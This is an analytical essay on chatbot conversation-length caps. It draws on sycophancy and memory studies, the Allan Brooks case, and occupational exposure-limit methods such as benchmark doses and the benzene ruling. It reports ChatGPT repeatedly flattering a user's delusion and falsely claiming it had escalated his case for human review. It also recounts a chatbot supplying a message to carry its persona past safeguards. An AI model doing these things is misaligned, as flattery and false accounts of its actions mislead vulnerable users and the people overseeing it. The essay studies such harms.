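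A turn cap relies on the context growing with each turn, but compaction shrinks the context partway through a conversation. Suppose every turn adds 500 words, and the product condenses everything into a 500-word summary whenever the context reaches 10,000 words. That first happens at the end of turn 20. After turn 21, the context holds 1,000 words, as much as after turn 2 of a new conversation. A cap at turn 30 would end the conversation with 5,500 words in the context, just over half of the 10,000 it held at turn 20 before compaction.

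If drift comes from the sheer amount of text, compaction already limits it, and a cap adds little except an interruption. If drift comes from what the text contains, the effect of compaction depends on what the summary keeps. A note that "the user has developed a new mathematical framework" would preserve the false premise and drop the exchanges in which someone had doubted it. The summary could also carry over the drift if the same model writes it from the same context. But a summary limited to the user's practical goals might work well as a partial reset that nobody notices.

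### Memory between conversations

For assistants with memory, even the first turn of a new conversation may contain material from old ones. *PersistBench* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among these assistants. Judging from hidden instructions that users have extracted, these products usually insert a fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation, mostly facts about the user and preferences. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the New York Times that when someone starts a fresh chat, "it's actually not fresh" (reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*).

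Memory can not only weaken a reset but also make sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception over several turns, then tested whether models put agreement with the user ahead of the correct answer. Across three memory systems and five models, sycophancy was worse when the model worked from stored memories than when it had the chat history. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation, plausibly because extraction keeps what the user believes and loses the context that would cast doubt on it.

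This comparison is close to the one a cap creates, because a forced reset leaves the model with only the notes instead of the full conversation history. The test concerns factual misconceptions in synthetic conversations, so the result may not extend to everyday products. If it does, a cap could make an assistant more sycophantic than letting the conversation continue. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants correctly choose when to ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it. A company could also switch memory off after a forced reset, but users would then have to explain themselves again.

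Some users take an assistant's memory of past chats as a sign of something extraordinary. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe a man they call James, who had no psychiatric history and, over twelve weeks of conversations, came to believe he was on a mission to save the world. OpenAI introduced cross-chat memory to ChatGPT during that period, and encountering it led him to form new beliefs.

### Users who restore their chatbot

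Users can also restore the old conversation's influence themselves. Moore and colleagues found that some of the 19 people who had reported harm from chatbots devised elaborate rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot into new sessions and check that it was still the same one. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted the message it supplied into several conversations and kept refining it. In its replies, the chatbot then described the message as having caused "emergent behavior". Six of the logs contained rituals of some kind, but the researchers do not separately count those meant to transfer a persona.

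These users are far from typical, but they are the people a cap most needs to help. A persona may take hours of conversation to produce, but they can bring it back in seconds by pasting in a description of it. A shorter cap would make them paste more often, and they would presumably get better at it.

Carry-over can greatly reduce the benefit of a cap, as the invented rising curve used earlier illustrates. Over 100 turns, a cap of 10 prevented 89 percent of the bad replies, assuming every new conversation started at the risk of turn 1. If carry-over makes each conversation after the first start at the risk of turn 21, the cap prevents only 53 percent. If those conversations start at the risk of turn 46, it prevents only 9 percent.

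### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, shows that a fresh start can work well but may be hard to get. Brooks had no history of mental illness. According to DT Next, he spent 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million. The conversation began with a question about pi, but the replies soon turned from plain explanation to flattery. Eight hours later, when Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He came to believe that he had found a formula that could break the encryption protecting global payments, and he contacted the US National Security Agency to warn it. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

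Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and ran some of them through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 percent affirmed his uniqueness. The case is weak evidence for premise 1, because a single sample can't show whether these rates rose during the exchange and the first false reassurance came on the first day.

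ChatGPT also kept making false statements after Brooks recognized the delusion. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), when Brooks wanted to report what had happened to OpenAI, ChatGPT claimed that it had escalated the conversation for human review and submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored.

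Adler recommends, among other things, nudging users to end sessions early and start new ones, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress, and it mentioned encouraging breaks during long sessions.

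A conversation with no history finally helped Brooks. He described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The reporters later gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the original exchange and had each model write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the exchange the excerpt came from. So Gemini rejected the story when Brooks presented it in a single message but went along with it when given excerpts from the transcript.

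This is about as close as a single case can come to testing premise 3, and the result favors resets. But Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini, and he already had doubts, which probably affected how he phrased the question. Also, excerpts of fewer than 20 messages, or about ten turns, were enough to reproduce the behavior. It could therefore occur well within a cap of 20 or 30 turns, and a user could paste an excerpt of that length into a new chat.

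The reporters counted more than 5,000 exchanges. If each was one turn, Bing's later cap of 30 turns would have interrupted Brooks about 170 times. Any of those interruptions might have led him to ask the skeptical question he eventually put to Gemini, but he seems at least as likely to have opened the next chat by asking to continue the work. ChatGPT had cross-chat memory by then, switched on by default, and several of his friends had also come to believe in the discovery. A million words is also many times what fits in the context window of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Most of the old text must therefore have been missing from the context of any given reply, yet Brooks kept believing in the discovery.

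### Warning signs that a reset deletes

Ending a conversation can also remove text that protects the user. If someone writes at turn 4 that she no longer wants to be alive, a reset at turn 20 makes her question about medication at turn 22 look harmless. A cap can also hide a user's plan to hurt others by splitting a suspicious series of requests into separate chats that each look innocent.

OpenAI's May 2026 gains in long conversations, 50 percent for self-harm and 16 percent for harm to others, came from training ChatGPT to use such signs. OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 50 percent improvement could mean going from 20 to 30 percent safe responses or from 60 to 90, and a 16 percent improvement could mean going from 50 to 58 or from 80 to 93. With the lower starting rates, 70 and 42 percent of responses would still be unsafe. OpenAI also did not say how many conversations it tested,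 how long they were or how the gains varied with length, so nobody can use the figures to estimate risk at a given turn.

The tests that put the warning signs in one chat and the request in another are more relevant to resets. On these, OpenAI reported improvements of 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. If these are relative gains in the share of safe responses, the earlier system failed to respond safely at least 28 and 34 percent of the time, respectively. OpenAI designed these scenarios to be difficult, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But any forced reset could separate warning signs from a later request in the same way.

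OpenAI's safety summaries deliberately carry information from one conversation into later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, and ChatGPT uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an inaccurate note about someone's suicidal thoughts could affect how ChatGPT responds in several later chats. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't make ChatGPT noticeably worse in general, but the comparison didn't measure how often they lead ChatGPT to refuse innocent requests.

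A company could combine a cap with such notes, so that a reset deletes the persona and the flattery but keeps the warning signs. It would then need a system that can tell a warning sign from ordinary conversation, and that system could also decide when a conversation should end.

### Costs to the people interrupted

The most common drawback of ending a conversation is probably lost work. In the replay experiments described earlier, models scored lower on coding when they lost their previous replies. Khalid and colleagues warn that rewriting the context too often, or at the wrong moment, can lose critical details. In their tests, the smallest model had trouble condensing prompts that contained full data tables, and it scored slightly lower on writing table captions than it did with no resets.

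Laban and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this drawback, though they call it cumbersome. Before leaving a conversation, the user can ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. This requires one more turn, which a hard stop without notice would not allow. Warning users a few turns before the cap would at least let them save their work, but it would also make it easy to save a persona.

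Cutting off a user in distress could do more serious harm, but none of the studies discussed here measured what happens to people whose chatbot stops in the middle of a crisis. The nearest evidence concerns reminders that a chatbot isn't human. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius warns that reminding isolated people who have no other source of support "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". Losing that support altogether could plausibly be worse. But Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's transcript, told the New York Times that companies should interrupt excessively long conversations and suggest sleep. Brooks had been skipping meals and staying up late to talk to ChatGPT, so an interruption might have helped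 him regardless of its effect on the context.

For people who believe that their chatbot is conscious, a reset can look like a death. Moore and colleagues found that fear of the chatbot being erased was a consistent theme in the logs they studied and seemed to feed delusions about the companies that make chatbots. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective and bipolar disorder, who reportedly came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious entity he had met through ChatGPT. Police shot him dead in April 2025 after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. A rule that erased the supposed entity every 20 turns would give people more apparent evidence for such beliefs, though nobody has claimed that a turn cap or a reset caused them.

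### What users do after a limit

Premise 4 depends on what shares of interrupted users resume the same exchange, switch to another product, or stop. None of the studies discussed here measured these shares. The individual cases mostly involve people who resumed. Brooks reached the limits of ChatGPT's free version in his first week and paid $20 a month to continue. *You're Not Crazy*, a psychiatric case report, describes a woman whose delusions resolved fully during a hospital stay. After her discharge, she went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" and had long conversations with it about an evolving relationship. A prompt to start a new topic seems unlikely to end a habit that continued after a hospital stay.

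These cases almost certainly overstate how often people resume, because people who stop when they reach a limit don't appear in news stories or case reports. The cases also show that moving to another product can help, as it did when Brooks turned to Gemini.

A company with a cap could use its own logs to count how many users open a new chat within an hour of reaching the limit, and how often their first message repeats or continues the old conversation. It could not tell from the logs whether users who didn't come back had stopped or moved to a competitor, so it would have to ask a sample of them.

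## How occupational health sets exposure limits

Premise 5 requires a specific turn limit that prevents enough harm to justify its drawbacks. Occupational health agencies have decades of practice with a similar problem, deciding how much harmful dust, vapor or noise a worker may be exposed to. An *exposure limit* is the largest exposure a rule allows over a stated period. In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies hazards and recommends limits, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the limits that employers must obey. Much of the statistical guidance comes from two agencies with wider responsibilities, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

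### Hazard identification and exposure measurement

An agency begins with *hazard identification*, establishing whether a substance or other agent can cause illness or injury. In *NIOSH Chemical Carcinogen Policy*, Whittaker, Rice and colleagues (2016) explain that NIOSH starts from other bodies' cancer assessments where it can, then checks that they apply to workers. For instance, if a chemical causes tumors in animals only at the injection site, the finding may not apply to people who breathe it.

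The agency then needs to know how much the people or animals in each study were exposed to. Ideally, this comes from a study of workers with well-documented exposures and many years of follow-up, but old records are often poor. Stevens (1980), the lead Supreme Court opinion on benzene in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, gives an example. In 1977, NIOSH reported that leukemia was at least five times as common as expected among people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio plants in the 1940s. Its report wrongly suggested that the air there had generally contained no more than 15 parts per million (ppm). OSHA relied on the report for an emergency limit, then acknowledged that the study did not show leukemia below 25 ppm. The error invalidated the evidence about the dose, but not the evidence that benzene causes leukemia.

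The healthy worker survivor effect can also bias studies of workers. Animal experiments avoid that problem and give exact doses, but someone then has to convert them to human doses.

### No-effect levels and sample size

A *dose-response curve* shows how the frequency or severity of an effect changes with the amount of exposure. In a typical animal experiment, researchers give several groups different doses, leave one group untreated and count the affected animals in each.

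The traditional way to use such data is to pick one of the tested doses. The *no-observed-adverse-effect level*, or NOAEL, is the highest dose at which the study found no significant increase in harm. The *lowest-observed-adverse-effect level*, or LOAEL, is the lowest dose at which it found one. If animals given 50 units show no significant increase in harm over the untreated group, but animals given 100 units do, the NOAEL is 50 and the LOAEL is 100.

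It is tempting to read the NOAEL as a safe dose, but a small study can easily miss a large effect. If a dose harms each animal with probability p, then

chance that none of n animals shows the effect = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each animal has a 31 percent risk of falling ill, the chance that none in a group of ten does is still about 2.4 percent. An experiment in which none of ten animals falls ill therefore can't exclude a risk of up to about 31 percent, using the conventional 95 percent confidence interval. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) gives the corresponding figures as 17 percent for 20 animals and 7 percent for 50.

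Small studies tend to produce higher NOAELs, so a company may get a more lenient limit by testing fewer animals. The problem also affects ordinary studies. EPA cites simulations and reanalyses in which the response at doses that qualified as NOAELs was on average 5 to 20 percent above the untreated group's. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for EFSA, puts the average near 10 percent for outcomes that an animal either has or doesn't have.

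The method also ignores how steeply harm rises above the NOAEL, and the NOAEL can only be one of the doses the researchers happened to test.

### The benchmark dose

In 1984 Kenny Crump proposed an alternative that he called the "benchmark dose", although Mantel and Bryan had used a similar calculation for cancer in 1961. The analyst chooses a small increase in risk, the *benchmark response*, and then fits a curve to the results at every dose. The *benchmark dose* is the dose at which the curve shows that increase.

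For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually express the increase as *extra risk*:

extra risk at dose d = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)),

where P(d) is the probability of the effect at dose d and P(0) is its probability without exposure. The denominator is the share of animals that would have escaped the effect anyway. If 20 percent of untreated animals develop tumors, an extra risk of 10 percent means tumors in a tenth of the other 80 percent, for a total of 28 percent.

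Suppose the following curve fits an invented experiment:

extra risk = 1 − e^(−bd).

If the best estimate of b is 0.002, the extra risk reaches 10 percent at about 53 units, which is the benchmark dose. But a steeper curve might fit the same data almost as well, and if b could be as high as 0.003, the benchmark dose could be as low as 35 units. Regulators normally start from this *lower confidence bound*, or BMDL, which More and colleagues interpret as the dose below which the increase in risk is likely to be smaller than the benchmark response. Testing fewer animals generally widens the range and lowers the bound, so a weak study now leads to a stricter limit.

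The 10 percent figure is mainly a convention. EPA recommends always reporting the dose for 10 percent extra risk, because most animal cancer studies can barely detect anything smaller, but says that 10 percent is not a default starting point for limits. For severe effects, an analyst may choose 5 percent or less, and studies of people typically use 1 percent. The choice depends partly on what a study can detect and partly on how severe the effect is.

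Measurements such as body weight need another definition, because every animal has a weight and so there is no obvious count of affected animals. EPA prefers to use the smallest change that experts consider biologically significant. Without one, it suggests a shift in the average of one standard deviation, a measure of how much untreated animals vary. If the measurements are normally distributed, this shift produces about 10 percent extra risk of crossing a cutoff that only 1.4 percent of untreated animals cross.

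Fitting a curve can't make up for poorly chosen doses. If every tested dose produces the same elevated response, the whole rise must have happened below the lowest dose, and the benchmark dose could be just under that dose or many times smaller. EPA describes a simulation of developmental studies in which the best designs had two doses with responses above background, one of them near the benchmark response. With those designs, increasing the group size from 10 to 20 litters made almost no difference.

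Several curves may also fit the tested doses equally well but differ at lower ones. EPA's 2012 guidance generally recommends comparing them with a statistic that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. EFSA now prefers to average over a set of curves using Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to the possible values of the benchmark dose. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) supports this preference with data from a small, poorly designed experiment. The intervals from a standard resampling method changed a lot with the number of resamples, while the Bayesian intervals were stable.

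### Allowances for uncertainty

Agencies start from the BMDL, or from the NOAEL if no curve fits the data. For harms that probably have a threshold, they divide this dose by *uncertainty factors* that allow for differences between animals and people, differences among people, studies much shorter than a lifetime, and gaps in the data. If a study has no NOAEL because even its lowest dose did harm, EPA has routinely divided the LOAEL by a further factor of up to 10.

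In the invented experiment, dividing 35 units by 10 for differences between species and by another 10 for differences among people would give 0.35. These factors are based on evidence, but they are round numbers, so the result is much less precise than the curve it came from.

For most carcinogens, NIOSH assumes there is no known safe level and estimates the risk that remains at low doses. Unless there is clear evidence of another pattern, it assumes risk falls in proportion to dose. If the risk is 10 percent at 35 units, for example, it would be 1 in 1,000 at 0.35 units and 1 in 10,000 at 0.035.

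The first of those doses is the same 0.35 units that the uncertainty factors produced, so an agency could describe the same limit either as having a hundredfold margin or, if the straight line holds and people are as sensitive as the animals, as harming one worker in 1,000. The straight line is an assumption about doses too low to test. Whittaker and colleagues accept that for some carcinogens the true risk at low doses may be zero, and that an experiment is very unlikely to prove that it is.

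### Averages, short-term limits and ceilings

A limit also needs a period over which to measure exposure. The most common is an eight-hour workday, and the measure is the *time-weighted average*:

average = (C₁ × t₁ + C₂ × t₂ + …) / 8 hours,

where each C is a concentration and each t is the number of hours a worker spent breathing it. An average suits harms that build up over months or years, such as blood disease from benzene or lung disease from dust. Whether a worker breathes slightly more before lunch than after it probably matters little for these.

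A limit on average exposure alone can permit dangerous short exposures. The 1971 federal standard for benzene set an eight-hour average limit of 10 ppm. A worker who breathed 480 ppm for ten minutes and clean air for the rest of the eight hours would have averaged 10 ppm. According to Stevens, concentrations of 250 to 500 ppm can cause vertigo and nausea, and 20,000 ppm can kill within minutes. The standard prevented such episodes with two further limits, 25 ppm for ten-minute periods and a maximum peak of 50 ppm.

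A *short-term limit* averages exposure over a brief period, usually 15 minutes. It suits harms that develop within minutes, such as dizziness or irritation, and may also limit bursts that add to long-term harm. A *ceiling* is a concentration that exposure must not exceed at any moment, and it suits fast-acting poisons and irritants. For example, OSHA's ceiling for chlorine in general industry is 1 ppm. OSHA has not always used the terms this way. Its 1978 benzene rule combined an eight-hour average of 1 ppm with a "ceiling" of 5 ppm over any 15 minutes, which is a short-term limit as defined here.

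### How intensity and duration combine

An eight-hour average treats one hour at 8 ppm as equal to eight hours at 1 ppm. This is an application of *Haber's rule*, after the German chemist Fritz Haber, who worked on poison gas in the First World War:

C × t = k.

According to this rule, any combination of concentration C and time t with the same product k does the same harm. It is a reasonable approximation for some substances over some range of times. For many others, toxicologists get a better fit by adding an exponent:

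Cⁿ × t = k.

If n is greater than 1, intensity matters more than duration. Suppose 10 ppm of a gas causes a certain injury after 60 minutes. Haber's rule predicts the same injury from 60 ppm in 10 minutes. If n is 2, about 24 ppm causes it in 10 minutes, so a limit based on Haber's rule would be far too high. If n is less than 1, duration matters more, and long, weak exposures are worse than Haber's rule predicts.

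Neither equation includes recovery. If the body clears a substance or repairs the damage overnight, five short exposures on five days may do less harm than a single exposure of the same total length.

Limits on workplace noise show how much the exchange between intensity and time can matter. NIOSH recommends no more than 85 decibels for eight hours and halves the permitted time for every 3 decibels above that. OSHA's legal limit is 90 decibels for eight hours, and it halves the time for every 5 decibels:

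NIOSH hours = 8 / 2^((L − 85)/3),

OSHA hours = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5),

where L is the noise level in decibels, weighted for the sensitivity of human hearing.

| Noise level | Time allowed by NIOSH | Time allowed by OSHA |
|---|---|---|
| 90 decibels | 2 hours 31 minutes | 8 hours |
| 95 decibels | 48 minutes | 4 hours |
| 100 decibels | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| 105 decibels | 5 minutes | 1 hour |

OSHA allows about three times as much exposure time as NIOSH at 90 decibels and nearly 13 times as much at 105. The different starting levels explain only part of this gap. NIOSH halves the allowed time for every 3-decibel increase, which almost exactly doubles the sound's energy, so its rule is Haber's rule with energy in place of concentration. OSHA halves the time for every 5-decibel increase, which multiplies the energy by about 3.2 and corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6. The usual justification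 for OSHA's rule is that interruptions in workplace noise let the ear recover. This is reasonable for some jobs, but it makes the limit too lenient for jobs near a machine that runs all day.

When noise levels vary during the day, both agencies divide the time spent at each level by the time allowed at that level, then add the results. Under NIOSH's rule, four hours at 85 decibels use half of the daily allowance, and seven and a half minutes at 100 decibels use the other half.

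Even the stricter rule does not protect everyone. In 1998, NIOSH estimated that 40 years of work at 85 decibels would cause material hearing loss in about 8 percent of workers, compared with 25 percent at 90 decibels. It chose a level at which it judged the remaining risk tolerable, although a risk of 8 percent is not negligible.

### Significant risk and the benzene decision

When no dose is known to be safe, regulators can't decide where to set a limit from the data alone. In the 1970s, OSHA's policy was to presume that every carcinogen was dangerous at any dose unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. Under this policy, OSHA cut the limit for average benzene exposure over eight hours from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in 1978. OSHA estimated that the new rule would require about $266 million of investment in equipment and reduce the exposure of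 35,000 workers.

OSHA had good evidence that benzene was harmful at high concentrations but very little evidence of harm at 10 ppm. The only study that suggested a leukemia risk at such levels had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 were expected. The researchers did not treat this as proof, because all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals, and nobody in the study with much higher benzene exposure had died of leukemia.

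An industry witness offered a dose-response curve anyway, estimating that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate without producing its own. It said the benefits were "likely to be appreciable" but that it could not quantify them.

The Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980 by a 5–4 vote, though the five justices in the majority did not all give the same reasons. In the lead opinion, Justice Stevens held that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one more likely than not left a significant risk of material harm, and that a change could reduce it. Industry did not have to prove that the existing 10 ppm limit was safe.

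Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. The opinion left OSHA to choose a point within this millionfold range. OSHA has since generally treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life as clearly significant.

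The industry estimate was close to that level. Two deaths every six years would be 15 over 45 years, or 1 in 2,000 if the same 30,000 people worked throughout. OSHA might have been able to defend its limit if it had done this kind of calculation and argued that the true risk was higher. It later produced a risk assessment, and in 1987 it adopted the 1 ppm average again.

The decision allowed OSHA to act without certainty. The agency could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and risk protecting workers too much rather than too little. Stevens also pointed to monitoring as a safeguard. Under the 1978 rule, exposures above an *action level* of 0.5 ppm, half the limit, required regular air measurements and medical examinations. An agency can use such records to check its assumptions and tighten a limit that proves too lenient. Examinations may also reveal unusually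 susceptible workers before they suffer permanent damage.

### Feasibility and the remaining risk

In its benzene decision, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether OSHA also had to show that a limit's benefits justified its costs. The Court held in its cotton dust decision (1981) that OSHA did not. Once OSHA has found a significant risk from a toxic substance, it must reduce that risk as far as is feasible. A limit is feasible if the technology to meet it exists and the cost does not threaten the industry as a whole. A feasible limit can therefore be expensive, and can also leave many people at risk.

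OSHA's 2016 rule on crystalline silica illustrates the second problem. Workers breathe in silica dust when they cut stone or concrete, and it causes lung cancer and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rule set an eight-hour average limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, about half the previous limit for general industry and about a fifth of the one for construction. OSHA estimated that 45 years of exposure at the new limit would still cause roughly 5 to 23 extra deaths from lung cancer per 1,000 workers, not counting deaths from other lung disease and kidney disease.

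The risk that remains at the silica limit of 50 micrograms is still significant by OSHA's usual standard. The agency considered a limit of 25 micrograms but concluded that employers could not reliably achieve it in most of the affected work, so it made 25 the action level instead. OSHA set the limit at 50 because of feasibility, not because silica is harmless at that level.

NIOSH's target for carcinogens has also become stricter as technology has improved. It used to base its recommended limits on 1 extra cancer per 1,000 workers over 45 years, because employers could measure and achieve that level in many workplaces. It now aims for 1 in 10,000 and uses the lower confidence bound on the corresponding dose. Whittaker and colleagues attribute the change to 25 years of improvements in sensors, ventilation and other controls. The target could therefore become ten times stricter without new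 evidence that the chemicals were more dangerous.

If no validated method can measure a chemical at the target level, NIOSH sets its recommendation at the lowest concentration that laboratories can reliably measure. The estimated risk at that concentration may be well above 1 in 10,000. For carcinogens, NIOSH now calls its recommendations "risk management limits" instead of "recommended exposure limits", because most carcinogens have no known safe level. It advises employers to reduce exposure further where they can.

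During public consultation, several commenters objected to NIOSH recommending a single number. They wanted the agency, as a research body, to publish the exposure for each of several levels of risk and let OSHA choose among them. NIOSH agreed to publish estimates for risks from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, where the data allow, but kept its recommendation of 1 in 10,000 as a guide for employers.

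## Setting a turn cap from measurements

A company could try to derive a turn cap the way NIOSH derives an exposure limit, with conversation length as the dose and bad replies as the effect. Microsoft took Bing's five turns from usage figures, so its experience offers no model for this. The procedure would have seven steps:

1. Choose the harmful event and decide how severe it is.
2. Choose the measure of exposure, such as turns, tokens, minutes or days of use.
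3. Sample conversations by subject and by user group.
4. Estimate the risk per turn, r(t), at each length, with confidence intervals.
5. Choose an acceptable increase in risk over the first reply.
6. Find the length at which the curve reaches that increase, and take the lower confidence bound.
7. Compare the harm that a cap at that length would prevent with the use it would end.

Published data allow only a rough estimate of the right turn cap. The estimate ranges from one turn to no cap, depending on who is talking to the assistant and how much extra risk the company accepts.

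### The harmful event and the unit of length

The event has to be defined narrowly enough to count, and different events give different curves. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored replies on 13 kinds of mental health risk. One combined score captured 62 percent of the variation between conversations, and the next most important one separated dependence and avoidance from overt harm to others. They warn that making a chatbot more empathetic could reduce overt harm while making users more dependent on it. A company should therefore choose the event and its severity threshold before looking at the data, so that it can't pick whichever harm gives the most convenient cap.

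A written definition may not be enough if another model does the counting. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing standard of safety.

Turns are a reasonable stand-in for the amount of text in ordinary chats. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset of real conversations, replies averaged about 480 to 810 tokens at every turn, and users' messages stayed about the same length throughout. But conversations in different datasets differ a lot in total tokens. More than 90 percent of those in the older LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset had fewer than 1,000 tokens, while those in *ThoughtTrace* commonly had 2,000 to 5,000. A company whose users paste in contracts or code should probably measure tokens and convert the result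 to turns only if necessary.

Some harms can't be measured within a single conversation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they normally used AI. If loneliness builds up over months of use, the number of turns in one conversation is the wrong measure of exposure.

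### Sampling by subject and user group

Risk varies so much by subject that an average over all traffic is little use for setting a cap. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025 for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Software development made up about 40 percent of use and carried minimal risk, while about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions. A random sample would contain so much coding that a cap derived from it would be too loose for someone discussing a breakup, and it would still interrupt programmers for almost no benefit.

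The company would do better to sample the risky subjects heavily and estimate a separate curve for each, and to do the same for groups of users where it can. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran extra conversations with simulated users who had the same six aims but no psychiatric vulnerability, and the chatbots scored significantly lower for concerning behavior. But the company usually doesn't know which of its real users are vulnerable.

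The conversations should also come from the product itself, because a consumer product may add hidden instructions, memory and safety filters, any of which could change the curve. Weilnhammer and colleagues accessed the models through developers' interfaces, without these additions.

### Sample sizes for rare harms

Suppose a company wants to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies at turn 50 are harmful. It needs to test about 30,000 independent replies and find no harmful ones, because at a risk of 1 in 10,000, a sample that size has about a 5 percent chance of containing none. If one reply is harmful, the required sample rises to about 47,000, with no others harmful.

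Showing that risk has risen takes far more data. The usual approximation for comparing two rates, which the software library *evalci* (2026) also offers, gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent *power*). To distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, a company needs about 235,000 conversations per group. A study of 100,000 conversations at each length would therefore probably miss that doubling between turn 5 and turn 50.

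Few conversations last long enough to supply these numbers. *ShareChat* (2025) contains 142,808 real conversations with an average of 4.62 turns. In a sample from that dataset, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found a median of three exchanges for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one for Perplexity. If 1 percent of ShareChat's conversations reached turn 50, there would be about 1,400 replies at that turn. Even if all of them were harmless, the true risk of a harmful reply at that turn could be as high as 1 in 480. Companies can also have too little data from late turns. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Parakhin said that nobody reached Bing's 30-turn limit and that he never got close himself, though he used it to research papers all the time.

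Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 reaches turn 50. The company needs 30 million conversations to collect 30,000 replies at that turn. A service with 100 million conversations a day, the figure *Who's in Charge?* uses to illustrate the scale of a large chatbot, would have enough within eight hours. A service with 100,000 a day would need 300 days, and would probably have changed its model before then. It would have to start again after each change, because a new model, prompt or tool can alter r(t).

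These sample sizes also assume independent replies. As *evalci* notes, treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction from survey research, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the average number of replies from the same source and ρ is the correlation between them. If each user contributes five conversations with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8 and the 30,000 becomes 54,000. Several turns from one conversation are likely to be more alike than that. It is safest to take one reply per user at each length.

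A company can generate as many long conversations with simulated users as it can pay for. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to screen versions of a customer service agent at Nubank, a digital bank, before trying the best ones on customers. Across four versions that Nubank had already deployed, failure scores in simulated conversations correlated strongly with scores in real ones. The team also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model, which then raised the share of customers who finished without human help by 8.82 percentage points in a live test.

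Alcobaça and colleagues say their simulator need not reproduce real rates exactly, because they only compare one version with another. A turn cap, however, depends on the rate itself. Simulation could therefore show which caps are worth testing, but a company would still need data from real conversations to choose one.

### Errors that change with length

A judge that makes the same errors at every turn distorts the level of the curve, and a judge whose errors change with length can create a slope where there is none. If *sensitivity* is the share of bad replies that the judge flags and *specificity* is the share of good replies that it passes, then

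true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

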